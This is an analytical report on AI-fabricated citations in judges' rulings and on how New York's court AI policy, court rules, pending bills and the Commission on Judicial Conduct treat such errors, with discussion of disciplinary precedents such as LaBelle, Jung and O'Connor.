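The evidence for the Oklahoma case is a single sentence in the Queens Daily Eagle, which reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted to issuing fictitious citations generated by AI. The newspaper does not give the judge's name, the court, the date, the dispute, the tool or the person who noticed. The judge is probably the third of the three whom Reuters counted as having acknowledged AI-fabricated material, since Neals and Wingate are the other two. The judge also probably sits in a state court, because the newspaper refers to admissions by both state and federal judges. If so, the judge would answer to a state disciplinary body, as a New York judge would to the Commission, and the outcome would be a better guide to S.10741 than anything that happened to Neals or Wingate.

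In New York, the known cases all involve fabricated material in papers that parties filed, not in judges' rulings. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that Judge Linda Kevins of the state's Supreme Court warned in a January 2026 ruling that false citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. The sanctions and warnings over such filings show that New York judges catch some of them, but they may miss others.

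### How many judges use AI

The best data on judges' use of AI come from the Northwestern survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, with each group represented in proportion to its size. In December 2025 they emailed each judge in the sample a questionnaire of about five minutes, and 112 replied, a response rate of 22.3 percent.

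Most of the judges who reported using AI in their work did so only occasionally. Of all respondents, 22.4 percent used it weekly or daily, 19.6 percent monthly and another 19.6 percent rarely, while 38.4 percent had never used any of the listed tools. Northwestern University's announcement, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), emphasizes that more than 60 percent had used it at all. The researchers give a fairer reading in their paper, where they conclude that AI is present in chambers but not yet a routine part of most judges' decision-making.

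Even that result depends on who chose to answer. About 69 of the 112 respondents had used AI. If none of the 390 judges who didn't respond had used it, the share for the whole sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the wide range shows how much the result depends on assuming that the judges who answered resemble those who did not. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. The questionnaire also went out less than six weeks after Grassley published the two judges' admissions, so some judges may have preferred not to discuss the subject.

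What judges use the tools for matters more here than how often they use them. Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30 percent for themselves and by 39.8 percent for others in their chambers. Neals's intern used ChatGPT for the same task. Judges preferred products built for lawyers to general chatbots, but the legal products make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading legal research tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the current rate is probably lower, but a judge who assumes the tools make no errors will sometimes be wrong.

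Jaitley and colleagues found that about a third of judges allowed staff in their chambers to use AI, 20.4 percent prohibited it, and 17.6 percent discouraged it without formally banning it. Another 24.1 percent had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5 percent of the judges. Three-quarters of those who were offered it attended.

A ban does not fully solve the problem, since Neals had one. In Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, a judge named Goddard, who uses AI for some first drafts, says students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with it and may think that is fine. An oral rule is a weak defense against a habit newcomers consider normal.

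### Why nobody knows how common the problem is

The survey measured use rather than errors, and no one appears to have systematically counted fabricated citations in rulings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of AI hallucinations in court. It held 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor. But Charlotin tracks legal decisions about hallucinated content, so a case normally enters the list when a judge catches a party using such content, and a judge who is fooled by it writes no such decision.

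The only published breakdown dates from August 2025, when The Washington Times reported that four of the nearly 250 cases on the list involved judicial rulings. They were the opinions of Neals and Wingate, the Georgia divorce order and a case from India. These figures don't show how often judges make this mistake, because nobody records how many rulings have been checked.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of incidents in which judges had taken action over AI-tainted filings, and that it did not track them nationally. The federal judiciary is therefore unlikely to have its own count of judges' rulings that contain fabricated material.

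The known cases are probably a minority of the total. In the two federal cases, the losing sides were a company facing a class action and a state defending its own statute, and both had capable lawyers and a strong reason to read every line. The Georgia orders surfaced because someone appealed. A tenant who loses a motion in a busy trial court may have no lawyer to check the order, and most trial orders never reach an appeals court. The winning side has little reason to look for errors in its favor, and in *Shahid* the winner's lawyer had introduced them.

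Correcting a faulty ruling can also hide the error. Neals and Wingate both removed their rulings from public view, reasonably, because nobody should cite them. The public can still read the originals because the parties had attached copies to their own filings. If no party does so, a ruling can disappear from the docket within days, leaving only a note that a judge replaced it.

Some judges must also have come close to issuing such rulings without anyone hearing of it. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling part of a California lawsuit as a special master, someone a court appoints to assist it. He at first believed the false citations in a brief and almost put them into an order. He discovered they were false and ordered the plaintiff's law firms to pay $31,100, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025).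 Wilner disclosed this himself, but a judge who was persuaded and did not look up the cases would not know there was anything to disclose.

A count of AI errors could also be too high, because not every false citation comes from AI. One footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals mistakenly names Wingate as the judge in *CorMedix*, a kind of error people made long before chatbots. A count based on how errors look would include some of these human mistakes. Reuters' count required an admission, which leaves out all three Georgia orders. Neither method can show how much of the problem is new.

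Researchers could audit a random sample of trial court rulings by looking up every citation, which software can now largely do. They would learn within weeks how often judges cite cases that do not exist. Checking for invented quotations and false descriptions of real cases would take longer.

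## What do New York's courts already require of judges who use AI?

New York judges may use AI in their work only after taking a training course and only with software the state court system has approved. The court system set these conditions in its Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence, which Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas announced on October 10, 2025, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). The policy is internal, closer to an employee handbook than to a law. A separate court rule, Part 161, covers AI in the papers lawyers and litigants file.

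### Whom the policy binds

An advisory committee of more than 40 people drafted the policy. Its members included judges, law professors, the state's attorney general and two legislators. The full text is in the committee's first report, the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), which came out in January 2026.

The policy binds every judge and nonjudicial employee of the court system. It covers anything they do on a court-owned device and any court work they do on their own devices, so a judge who drafts an opinion on a private laptop must follow it. It also covers New York City's housing judges, whom S.10741 would probably not cover.

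It is less clear whether the October text covers law school interns. It does not mention them, and an unpaid intern may not be an employee. The clause on court work "performed on any device" probably covers them, but the court system should name them, since an intern used ChatGPT in Judge Neals's chambers.

### Approved tools, and the lack of one for legal research

Judges and staff may use only the generative AI products on a list that the court system's technology division keeps. The first list included the free version of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a general chatbot that runs inside the court system's Microsoft account. Lebovits reports that in May 2026 the court system took ChatGPT off the list and blocked it on court-owned devices. Most of the other products are for programmers and translators, or are not yet available.

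Judges have no approved AI tool for legal research. The courts' AI policy describes general-purpose programs, including private ones like Copilot Chat, as "not suitable for legal writing and legal research" because they may invent citations. The AI versions of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, are better suited to research but are not approved. In the summer of 2024, nearly 100 judges, court lawyers, clerks and librarians tried four such products, and a majority wanted the court system to buy the Westlaw and Lexis ones. The Lexis product met the state's security standards, but Westlaw's did not at the time.

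Judges in 47 states have Westlaw's AI product but New York's do not, according to Lebovits, who wants the court system to buy such tools. New York judges may not use it for court work even if they pay for it themselves. The restriction protects confidential material, but it also leaves a judge in a hurry with no AI tool except a general chatbot.

A judge who asks Copilot Chat for precedents may not be breaking the policy. The mandatory requirements are in its fifth part, while the statement about unsuitability is in the third, which explains how AI works. The fifth part adds only that a product's approval does not make it appropriate for every task, and that any judge or supervisor may forbid its use for a particular task. On that reading, the judge has ignored the court system's advice but has not violated a requirement, as long as the judge checks the answer.

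### Training and confidential data

Everyone must complete initial training before using a generative AI product for court work, and continuing training is also compulsory. By 2026 the initial training consisted of three courses, according to Lebovits: "Artificial Intelligence Foundations", "Introduction to Generative AI" and "AI and Sensitive Info Don't Mix". The committee's members also helped run separate sessions for judges in 2025, including one for new judges that focused on how to handle lawyers who misuse AI.

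Users may not enter private or privileged information into a program that runs on a public model, meaning one outside the court system's control that may share what users type. The ban covers party names, docket numbers and every document filed in court, even a public one, because a judge might later seal the case.

Copilot Chat runs on a private model, so these limits do not apply to it in the same way. But Microsoft logs the prompts and responses, and court administrators may retrieve them for disciplinary or litigation purposes, so Lebovits advises judges to treat prompts as institutional records, not private notes. In a dispute over an invented case, the log could show whether Copilot Chat supplied it and what the judge or clerk had asked for. There would be no such log if a clerk broke the policy by using a chatbot on a personal phone.

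### Checking the output

Anyone who uses a generative AI program to produce a document must "thoroughly review" the content and revise it so that it is accurate, appropriate and free of unfair bias. The explanatory part of the policy also makes each user responsible for independently confirming that the content includes nothing fabricated, even when they use the AI features of a legal database.

The policy lets users decide how to check. It does not require anyone to open each cited case, keep a record of the check or have a second person repeat it, as Judge Wingate's chambers now do. It also does not require a judge to tell the parties that AI was used to prepare a ruling.

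The policy makes judges responsible for everything in their opinions and orders, and they may not delegate a decision to anyone or anything else. A judge could not excuse a false citation by saying that a clerk or a chatbot supplied it.

However, the duty to review covers only content that the user produced with AI. It does not apply if a judge copies an invented case from a lawyer's brief, or signs a proposed order that contains one, because nobody in chambers has used AI. The policy therefore offers the least protection against false citations in court filings, which are the main known source of them in New York.

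### The committee's advice on judicial ethics

The ninth appendix to the annual report contains the committee's most detailed advice for judges and their staff, but none of it is binding. A subcommittee wrote it without the Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics, which answers judges' questions about proper conduct. The subcommittee called its points considerations and recommendations because only the court system's leaders or the ethics committee can set standards. At that time, the ethics committee had issued no formal opinion on AI.

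Under these recommendations, a judge may use approved tools to help draft or edit an opinion but must remain its author and do the legal analysis. AI may assist with traditional research but should not replace it. Judges and staff must verify any AI-generated citation, quotation or case description in an authoritative source, and they may not rely on an AI tool to do so. This is sensible because a chatbot that has invented a case may also confirm that it exists.

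The body of the report does list citation checking among the tasks AI may help with. The two passages are compatible if a judge uses software to flag doubtful citations in a brief and then has a person look them up. Together, they would allow this useful safeguard, which the Interim Policy does not require.

The appendix also advises judges not to use AI to investigate facts or add to the evidence. This advice would cover an invented witness statement, though S.10741 would not.

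The existing conduct rules on outside advice are harder to apply to AI. A judge may consult their own staff freely, but may consult a disinterested legal expert only after telling the parties who the expert is, giving them a copy of any written advice and letting them respond. Lebovits notes that an AI tool does not fit neatly into either category. If the ethics committee decided that a chatbot's answer on a point of law was outside advice, judges would have to disclose it, a much heavier obligation than any in the Interim Policy. The committee seems more likely to treat the tool as research software, which also seems more workable.

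The subcommittee hoped to propose more formal guidelines during 2026. Lebovits's August 2026 article mentions none and still describes the rules on permissible use as uncertain. The conclusion of the New York State Unified Court System's annual report calls it "reckless" to use AI tools without a basic understanding of how they work. The Commission could quote that sentence to a judge who had skipped the training, although the committee was not defining a legal standard.

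### Part 161 and the papers that lawyers file

Zayas adopted Part 161 on March 25, 2026, effective June 1, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Part 161 applies in civil and criminal cases to briefs, affidavits and other papers that lawyers or parties prepare for a court. It does not apply to evidence or to anything a judge writes.

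Under the policy in this rule, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI or require them to disclose that use when they file. A judge who still wants a rule on AI may adopt one, and the court system encourages judges to use the model it includes with the policy. Under the model rule, anyone who prepares a paper with AI must review it carefully and "independently ensure that it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Signing the paper certifies that the signer has done this, and a false certification may lead to sanctions.

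The duty to review appears in the model, which binds people only in the courtrooms of judges who adopt it, though Paykin describes the duty as part of the statewide rule. The distinction matters little for lawyers, because older rules impose much the same duty everywhere. Under Part 130 of the court rules, a signature already certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the paper is not frivolous. The lawyers' professional rules also forbid knowingly false statements of law to a court.

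The committee explained its preference in a memorandum of October 24, 2025. A ban would be hard to obey, since a lawyer may use AI in everyday software without knowing it, and would rule out many valuable uses. The committee also thought disclosure serves no purpose. A lawyer whose paper contains an invented case faces sanctions whether or not AI was involved, and the use of AI is irrelevant if the lawyer has checked everything.

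This argument is strong on punishing fabricated citations but weaker on detecting them. A judge who reads a brief does not yet know whether the lawyer checked it, and a disclosure might help a busy law clerk decide which citations to look up first. The committee replied that suspicion is unwarranted if the lawyer has done the work, but the clerk does not yet know whether the lawyer has. Still, disclosure would be a poor guide, because careful lawyers would disclose harmless uses and careless ones might disclose nothing. The clerk would do better to check every citation that the ruling will repeat. The policy also lets a judge ask about AI later, once a citation looks suspicious.

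In late July 2026, nearly two months after Part 161 took effect, at least five trial judges in Brooklyn, Manhattan and Queens still had rules requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, according to Lebovits. One of them, Justice Aaron Maslow, requires lawyers to identify the tool and the affected passages, and to alert him to hallucinations in the other side's papers. The last requirement could do more than disclosure to keep false citations out of his rulings.

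### How a New York court treats a lawyer's false citations

In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, Kevins (2026) sanctioned two lawyers and their firm over a brief with false citations. The plaintiffs had sued an architect after the wooden frame of their house collapsed during building work, and they asked the court to strike his 36 defenses. On November 17, 2025, a junior lawyer at the architect's law firm filed an opposition that cited two nonexistent cases, attributed an invented quotation to one of them, and misdescribed two real cases.

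The junior lawyer had copied much of the text from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated lawsuit. A Manhattan judge had already condemned that brief for citing nonexistent cases. The junior lawyer denied using AI and said she had found the brief on Westlaw. Justice Kevins was not convinced, partly because the firm had recently acquired Westlaw's AI version, but she held that citing nonexistent cases is sanctionable however they got into the filing.

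Kevins also found that the junior lawyer had not intended to deceive the court, but she was still penalized because she had filed the citations without checking them. Her supervisor was responsible too. He had seen no sign of a problem during his review and admitted that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", which Kevins considered incompatible with supervising someone who had access to AI.

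On January 27, 2026, ten weeks after the filing, Kevins struck the opposition, fined each of the two lawyers $1,000, and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs and give its client a copy of the decision. She recommended courses on AI but did not require them, and she did not refer anyone for professional discipline.

Other New York courts have been harsher or more lenient. In January 2026, an appeals court in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* fined a lawyer $7,500 and his client $2,500 after filings that cited 23 fabricated cases. Another appeals court fined a man without a lawyer $250 for citing one fabricated case. Lebovits, sitting as a judge in August 2026, imposed no sanction for one quotation that he assumed AI had fabricated. Judges evidently use discretion, but they can act immediately, in the same lawsuit and at the other side's request.

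### Assembly Bill 8546

Some legislators want to add a disclosure requirement to these rules. Assemblymember Charles Lavine introduced Assembly Bill 8546, the counterpart of Senator Hoylman-Sigal's S.2698, in May 2025. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2025), as the bill is titled, would require anyone who drafted a paper in a civil case with generative AI to attach a separate affidavit disclosing this and certifying that a human had verified the content. Like S.10741, the bill will probably lapse at the end of the year.

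Paykin argues that the bill is unnecessary because courts have punished AI fabrications under existing rules in every reported case. He cites fines under Part 130 and a statute that allows triple damages against a lawyer who deliberately deceives a court. He also objects that the bill has no penalty for omitting the affidavit and defines generative AI broadly enough to cover spell-checkers, translation software and a phone's calendar. Part 161 also defines AI broadly, but this does little harm because nobody has to file anything extra under it for using a spell-checker.

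The enforcement record shows that judges can punish false citations, but it doesn't show that the threat of punishment prevents them. Damien Charlotin's list of AI hallucinations in court held about 1,394 cases when Paykin wrote, and it had grown by more than half by October 2026. An affidavit would probably not help much either, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases may well sign an affidavit without reading them. Paykin is right about this bill, but his argument doesn't settle whether judges need a new rule, because the sanctions he relies on don't apply to them.

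### What happens to a judge who breaks the policy

The Interim Policy sets no penalty for judges or law clerks who breach it. It assigns no office to investigate a judge's breach and does not make such a breach misconduct in itself. It provides only that the existing rules of judicial conduct, which the Commission enforces, continue to apply.

The court system also had no program for monitoring compliance at the end of 2025. A subcommittee of the advisory committee planned to consider during 2026 whether the courts could and should develop a way to monitor and evaluate how their personnel use AI. The logs in Copilot Chat would make monitoring easier, though someone would still have to read them.

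The parties to a lawsuit cannot enforce the policy. In *Cassata*, the plaintiffs' lawyers found the false citations, asked for sanctions and recovered $8,000. If they had missed the citations and Kevins had repeated them in a ruling, the plaintiffs could have appealed. But they could not have sought a fine or legal costs from her under Part 130, which covers only lawyers and parties.

A judge who uses an unapproved chatbot violates the policy even after reading every case it cites and correcting the errors, while a judge who copies an invented case from a brief into an opinion without looking it up does not. S.10741 would hold only the second judge accountable, and only if the citation was material and the failure to check was reckless.

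## How does New York discipline judges now, and what would the bill add?

The Commission on Judicial Conduct can already admonish, censure or remove a judge for misconduct, and no law limits it to a fixed list of offenses, so it could charge a judge for citing an invented precedent. But New York ordinarily leaves mistakes of law to the appeals courts, and a false citation looks at first like a mistake of law. How much S.10741 would add depends on what the exceptions to that rule already cover.

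### The Commission's powers and members

Article VI, section 22 of the state constitution (New York State Senate, *Commission on judicial conduct*, 2014) establishes the Commission and allows it to discipline a judge "for cause". The section's examples of cause include misconduct in office, persistent failure to perform judicial duties, and conduct "prejudicial to the administration of justice", but the list is introduced by "including, but not limited to". A ruling that rests on invented law could fit the first or last of these examples, but it would not need to fit any of them to be cause for discipline.

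The Commission has eleven members, who serve four-year terms without pay. The governor appoints four, the chief judge of the Court of Appeals appoints three, and the majority and minority leaders of the legislature's two houses appoint one each. Tembeckjian, the administrator who runs the Commission's staff, emphasizes in *Statement of Robert H. Tembeckjian* (2026) that nobody appoints a majority. He counts four judges, five lawyers and two people who are neither. The chair is Joseph Belluck, a Manhattan lawyer, and the vice chair is Taa Grays, president of the state bar association, according to Law360's *NY Judicial Watchdog Re-Elects Leaders Unanimously*.

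The Commission can issue an admonition, which is a public reprimand, or a censure, which is a more severe one. Beyond that, it can only determine that a judge should lose the office or should retire because of a disability. For lesser faults, it sends a confidential letter of caution. It cannot fine a judge or impose a short suspension as punishment. Justice Kevins could fine two lawyers $1,000 each over false citations, but if a judge made the same mistake, the Commission could only caution or reprimand the judge, or determine that the judge should lose the office.

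### From complaint to determination

If a company loses a contract dispute and its lawyer discovers that a precedent cited in the ruling does not exist, the company can send a signed, written complaint to the New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct. Under *Judiciary Law Article 2-A*, which governs the procedure, the Commission must then either investigate the complaint or dismiss it as lacking merit on its face. The Commission can also act without an outside complaint, for example after reading about the ruling in a newspaper, but its administrator must first sign a written complaint.

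The staff often begin with a preliminary inquiry. They read the court file and transcripts and interview the lawyers (Powelson, 2026, *Complaints against NY judges hit all-time high*). If the matter looks serious, the Commission opens an investigation, in which it can subpoena witnesses and documents and require the judge to appear, with a lawyer, for questioning. These powers would matter a great deal in a case about a false citation, because drafts, emails between the judge and a law clerk, and chatbot logs could show who found the precedent and whether anyone had opened it. The company that lost the lawsuit would have little chance of getting these records itself.

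When the Commission decides a hearing is warranted, the administrator signs a formal written complaint containing the charges. The judge has 20 days to answer. The Commission may appoint a referee, a lawyer who is neither a judge nor connected with the Commission, to hear the evidence and report on it. The judge may call witnesses and cross-examine opposing ones. The judge must also receive any favorable evidence at least five days before the hearing. The judge and the administrator can avoid a hearing by agreeing on the facts, if the Commission approves.

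At least eight Commission members must take part in the decision, and six must agree. The Commission sends its determination to the chief judge of the Court of Appeals, and the judge facing discipline has 30 days after receiving a copy to ask that court for review. The court reviews both the facts and the law anew and may choose a lighter sanction, a heavier one or none, so a judge who challenges a censure risks removal. If the judge does not ask for review, the Commission issues an admonition or censure itself, but a removal still needs an order from the Court of Appeals. A judge the court removes can never again hold judicial office in the state.

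Only the judge can ask for review. The Commission would have to notify the company if it dismissed the complaint, but the company could not appeal under the statute.

### The figures for 2025

The Commission received 3,363 complaints in 2025, ten more than in 2024 and the fifth annual record in a row. The table combines figures from Powelson's article in the Queens Daily Eagle and from Abusive Discretion's *NY Judicial Conduct Commission Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a post on a website about judicial discipline.

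| Stage or result in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New complaints | 3,363 |
| Preliminary inquiries | 582 |
| New investigations | 141 |
| Judges against whom the Commission authorized formal charges | 23 |
| Confidential letters of caution | 31 |
| Public decisions | 25 |

The 25 public decisions were 15 resignations in which the judge publicly agreed never to return to the bench, seven censures and three admonitions. The Commission removed no judges that year, though removal has been more common over its whole history. Tembeckjian reports 994 public outcomes since 1978: 185 removals, 159 permanent resignations, 359 censures and 291 admonitions.

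About one complaint in 24 led to a new investigation. Powelson explains that the Commission dismissed most complaints outright, usually because the complainant was unhappy with the result of a case, not with the judge's conduct. A complaint about a false citation will often look like one of these, because the person who writes it has normally lost and will probably argue that the judge got the law wrong. The staff would have to notice, among several hundred such letters a month, that this one is about a different kind of problem.

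The Commission on Judicial Conduct's staff have less time for each complaint than they once did. In the 1978–79 fiscal year, the Commission had 63 employees and received 641 new complaints. In 2024–25 it had 52 employees and received 3,353, and for 2026–27 it requested a flat budget of $9.33 million. S.10741 would probably bring in more complaints, and those alleging that a judge misdescribed a real case would take staff the longest to check.

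### What stays confidential

The complaint, the investigation, the formal charges and the hearing are all confidential unless the judge asks in writing to make them public. Otherwise, the statute makes the findings and the record of the proceedings public only after the Commission has determined that it should discipline the judge and the judge has received the determination. If the Commission dismisses a complaint or sends a letter of caution, the matter normally stays confidential.

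A judge can also resign before the case is over. In 2025, 13 judges resigned while under investigation without publicly agreeing never to return to the bench. Belluck and Tembeckjian count more than 650 judges who have resigned since 1978 to avoid further action, according to Abusive Discretion. Current law gives the Commission 120 days after a resignation to finish a case, and only if the sanction is removal, which few cases of false citation would justify.

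Another pending proposal would change this. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the judiciary law* (2025) would extend the Commission's jurisdiction over judges who resign or retire while under investigation or formal charges. The New York State Senate's counterpart, *Senate Bill S4859A*, has reached an Assembly committee. The idea goes back to Chief Judge Janet DiFiore's resignation in 2022, which Law360 says let her evade scrutiny. The reform would also make formal charges public, as its supporters say 38 other states do. Like S.10741, it will lapse with the current legislative term. Without it, a judge charged under Hinchey's bill could resign before the determination, and the public might never learn of the charge.

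### Rules that a false citation could already breach

The Commission evaluates judges' conduct under the Rules Governing Judicial Conduct (22 NYCRR Part 100). The most relevant provision is section 100.3(B)(1), which requires a judge to be faithful to the law and to maintain professional competence in it. A judge who presents an invented case as binding has not been faithful to the law, and failing to recognize that the case is invented, or to check, is a problem of competence.

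Section 100.2(A) also requires judges to respect and comply with the law and to act in a way that promotes public confidence in the judiciary. This is broad enough to cover nearly any embarrassing ruling, so it rarely settles anything alone. Section 100.3(C) is more useful because it requires judges to hold their staff to the standards of fidelity and diligence that apply to the judges. If an intern in New York did what Judge Neals's intern did, the Commission could ask what instructions the judge had given and who was supposed to check the work. S.10741 depends on the judge's own knowledge or recklessness and has no separate duty of supervision.

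None of these rules requires recklessness. As written, section 100.3(B)(1) covers a judge who was merely careless, so it is broader than Hinchey's bill.

The rules also bind some people whom the Commission cannot discipline. A court attorney-referee is a lawyer employed by the courts who hears certain matters in place of a judge. The New York State Unified Court System's *Opinion 26-37* addresses a question from a referee who had received a memorandum with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, apparently generated by AI. It says that referees must follow the judicial conduct rules when they perform judicial functions. But the Commission has jurisdiction only over judges and justices. If a referee missed the fabrications and repeated them in a decision, the referee would have breached the rules, and the court system, not the Commission, would have to respond.

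### Why a mistake of law normally goes to appeal

If a judge applies the wrong legal test, the losing side can appeal and a higher court can correct the result, which discipline would not do. Discipline would also give judges a reason to choose the safest reading of a law over the one they believe is right, and it would let a body that includes non-lawyers decide legal questions that belong to appeals courts. An opinion in *Matter of Bauer*, a case in New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, accordingly describes errors of law in setting bail as "usually not grounds for judicial misconduct". But in several cases the same court has disciplined judges over how they applied the law.

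In *Matter of LaBelle*, the New York Court of Appeals (1992) censured a judge of the Saratoga Springs City Court for sending people to jail without setting bail. A statute required him to either set bail for or release anyone accused of less than a felony. The Commission had counted 96 violations involving 44 defendants between 1986 and 1989 and determined that he should be removed from office.

The court accepted only part of this. It found that the Commission had inflated the numbers, in one instance by counting one jail stay as five cases because the defendant faced five charges, and had overlooked laws that let a judge hold some defendants without bail. For about 16 defendants awaiting psychiatric examination, the statutes were ambiguous, and the court held that choosing one reading over the other could not be misconduct. It also excused an inadvertent failure to set bail. In the remaining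 cases, about 24, the judge had no legal justification and had conceded that he knew what the law required. The court concluded that he had "knowingly committed legal error and engaged in sanctionable conduct". Four of its judges thought censure was enough, and the other three would have removed him.

*LaBelle* settles one half of Hinchey's test, because if a judge who knowingly denies bail against the law commits misconduct, so does a judge who knowingly cites a case that does not exist. The case also anticipates the bill's exclusion for good-faith interpretation, especially in the version Bot Mutiny reports, which is limited to unsettled law. But it also shows a risk in the bill's wider definition of fabricated authority. The Commission misread several criminal statutes in a case that could have ended a judge's career. Under S.10741 it would have to decide whether a judge had misdescribed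 a precedent, which can be as difficult as interpreting a statute.

Repeated legal errors can also amount to misconduct. The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Jung (State Commn. on Jud. Conduct)* (2008) concerned a Family Court judge in Fulton County who, in five cases in 2005, sentenced parents to jail after denying them a hearing or a lawyer. Three of them had missed their hearings because they were already in custody. The judge's unwritten policy required people in jail to ask to be brought to court, and he expected them to learn of it by "word of mouth". He refused a lawyer to a woman who could not read, saying she had asked too late. Higher courts freed three of the five parents. The judge told the Commission that he would not have handled any of the cases differently.

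The judge argued that he had made legal errors at most. The court replied that error and misconduct can overlap, and that "a pattern of fundamental legal error may be 'serious misconduct'". The court unanimously removed him in October 2008, more than three years after the hearings.

Ten years later, the New York Court of Appeals decided *In the Matter of Terrence C. O'Connor*, removing a Queens civil court judge from office. He had struck testimony and dismissed two cases because a lawyer kept saying "okay" after a witness's answers, and had ordered people to pay legal fees without hearing them first. He had also refused to cooperate with the Commission, which weighed heavily against him. The court rejected a narrow reading of *Jung* and held that legal error can be misconduct even when no fundamental right is at stake, particularly if the judge shows "willful disregard for the proper administration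 of justice".

The court also distinguished a 1977 case in which a judge sentenced a defendant without his lawyer present, realized the mistake later that day, and started again. That error was inadvertent and harmless, whereas nobody had repaired the damage in O'Connor's cases. On this reasoning, a New York judge who promptly withdrew a ruling with a false citation would already be in a much better position than one who defended it.

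Serious ignorance of the law can be enough for discipline. In April 2026, according to Abusive Discretion (2026), the Commission determined that John Skinner, a town justice in Herkimer County who is not a lawyer, should be removed. He had held private conversations with defendants about their cases, dismissed charges without notice to the prosecution, and accepted a guilty plea from someone with limited English without an interpreter. The Commission had censured him once before, and he did not answer the new charges. Commenting on the case, Tembeckjian said that "mistakes made in good faith are appealable," but that the bench has no room for judges who disregard or do not understand fundamental legal principles.

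### Is the bill redundant?

These cases support the objection that a new section of the Judiciary Law would only repeat, for one kind of mistake, what the Commission can already do about all of them. The constitution gives the Commission power over misconduct of any kind, Part 100 requires judges to be faithful to the law, and the Court of Appeals has upheld discipline for legal error since long before chatbots.

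The objection is correct for knowing fabrication. *LaBelle* covers it, and a judge who invented a precedent on purpose would be very unlikely to escape discipline because no statute mentions invented precedents. The objection is also mostly correct for repeated fabrication. A judge who issued a third ruling with false cases after two warnings would resemble the judge in *Jung*, though the judge's lawyer would argue that false citations about, say, a contract deadline are not "fundamental" errors.

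The objection is much weaker for a single ruling that a judge signed recklessly. LaBelle knew the law, Jung and O'Connor repeated their errors over several cases, and Skinner did not understand the basics of his job. None of these decisions holds that one reckless false citation is misconduct. The Commission could argue that conscious disregard of a serious risk amounts to the "willful disregard" in *O'Connor*. It could also argue, more persuasively, that citing an invented case is not a legal error. Leaving legal errors to appeal is meant to protect a judge's judgment about what the law means, and a judge who cites a decision that no court issued is not exercising that judgment. The mistake is closer to signing an affidavit without reading it. This argument ought to succeed, but the judge could answer that an appeals court can correct a false citation like any other mistake, and the outcome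 would be uncertain until the Court of Appeals ruled.

Such a ruling may be a long way off. The Commission is not publicly known to have disciplined any judge over AI, and Abusive Discretion's list of recurring kinds of misconduct from the 2026 annual report does not include it. A confidential letter of caution is possible, but it would give other judges no guidance. The Commission was still reviewing the bill's text in late November and has not said whether it needs the bill.

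S.10741 would therefore mainly add a named offense that includes recklessness. A judge charged under the new section could no longer answer by calling the citation an ordinary legal error. Naming the offense would also affect how staff screen the thousands of complaints they receive, when they set aside those about the result of a case. A complaint alleging that a ruling cites a nonexistent decision would match a statutory offense, so it would be harder to dismiss on its face.

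The list of factors would add less, because the Court of Appeals already weighs most of them. It recounted the violations in *LaBelle*, stressed in *Jung* that the judge would not change, and asked in *O'Connor* whether anyone had repaired the harm. Only the factor for verification procedures and training is really new, because it would direct attention to how a judge's chambers check their work. The list would not make penalties predictable, since the Commission would have to consider the factors but could weigh them as it liked.

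Supporters can also argue that a statute would give judges fair notice, though judges don't need to be told that citing imaginary cases is wrong. They might reasonably want to know how much checking is enough, such as whether to open every case in a lawyer's draft order or only the unfamiliar ones. The reported text does not specify this. The lawyer Richard Emery writes in *Demystifying the Operations of the Commission on Judicial Conduct* that the Commission's decisions have built up a body of disciplinary precedent, which judges can also learn from. One published decision about a false citation might teach judges more than the bill would, because it would describe what a particular judge did and failed to do. But a judge would have to make the mistake first, and Hinchey's stated aim is to act before that happens.

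The chief administrative judge could give judges advance notice faster by amending Part 100, with the approval of the Court of Appeals. A new sentence in section 100.3 could require judges to verify the authorities they cite. The change would not need a vote in the legislature, and it would avoid the dispute over whether the legislature may define judicial misconduct. It would also apply to the referees and housing judges whom the bill would probably miss. The court system has not proposed this change, which is an argument for using the bill to press for it, even if the bill never passes.

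The bill's exclusions for immaterial errors could also make discipline harder in some cases. Suppose a judge carelessly issued a dozen rulings, each with one false citation that made no difference to the result. Under current rules, the Commission could treat this as a failure of competence under section 100.3(B)(1). If S.10741 were law, the judge would argue that the legislature had considered false citations and decided that only material ones, included knowingly or recklessly, deserve discipline. The Commission would reply that its power comes from the constitution and that a statute cannot reduce it. Hinchey could prevent this argument by adding a sentence that says the new section does not limit the Commission's existing powers. Neither detailed account of the bill mentions such a sentence.

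### Referral to the Assembly

In New York, the legislature can remove judges, as the Commission can. Two-thirds of both houses can vote out a judge of the Court of Appeals or a justice of the Supreme Court, and two-thirds of the Senate can remove most other judges if the governor recommends it. The Assembly can also impeach. The Queens Daily Eagle calls the Commission the only authority in the state that can publicly admonish or remove a judge, which is nearly right for reprimands but wrong for removal.

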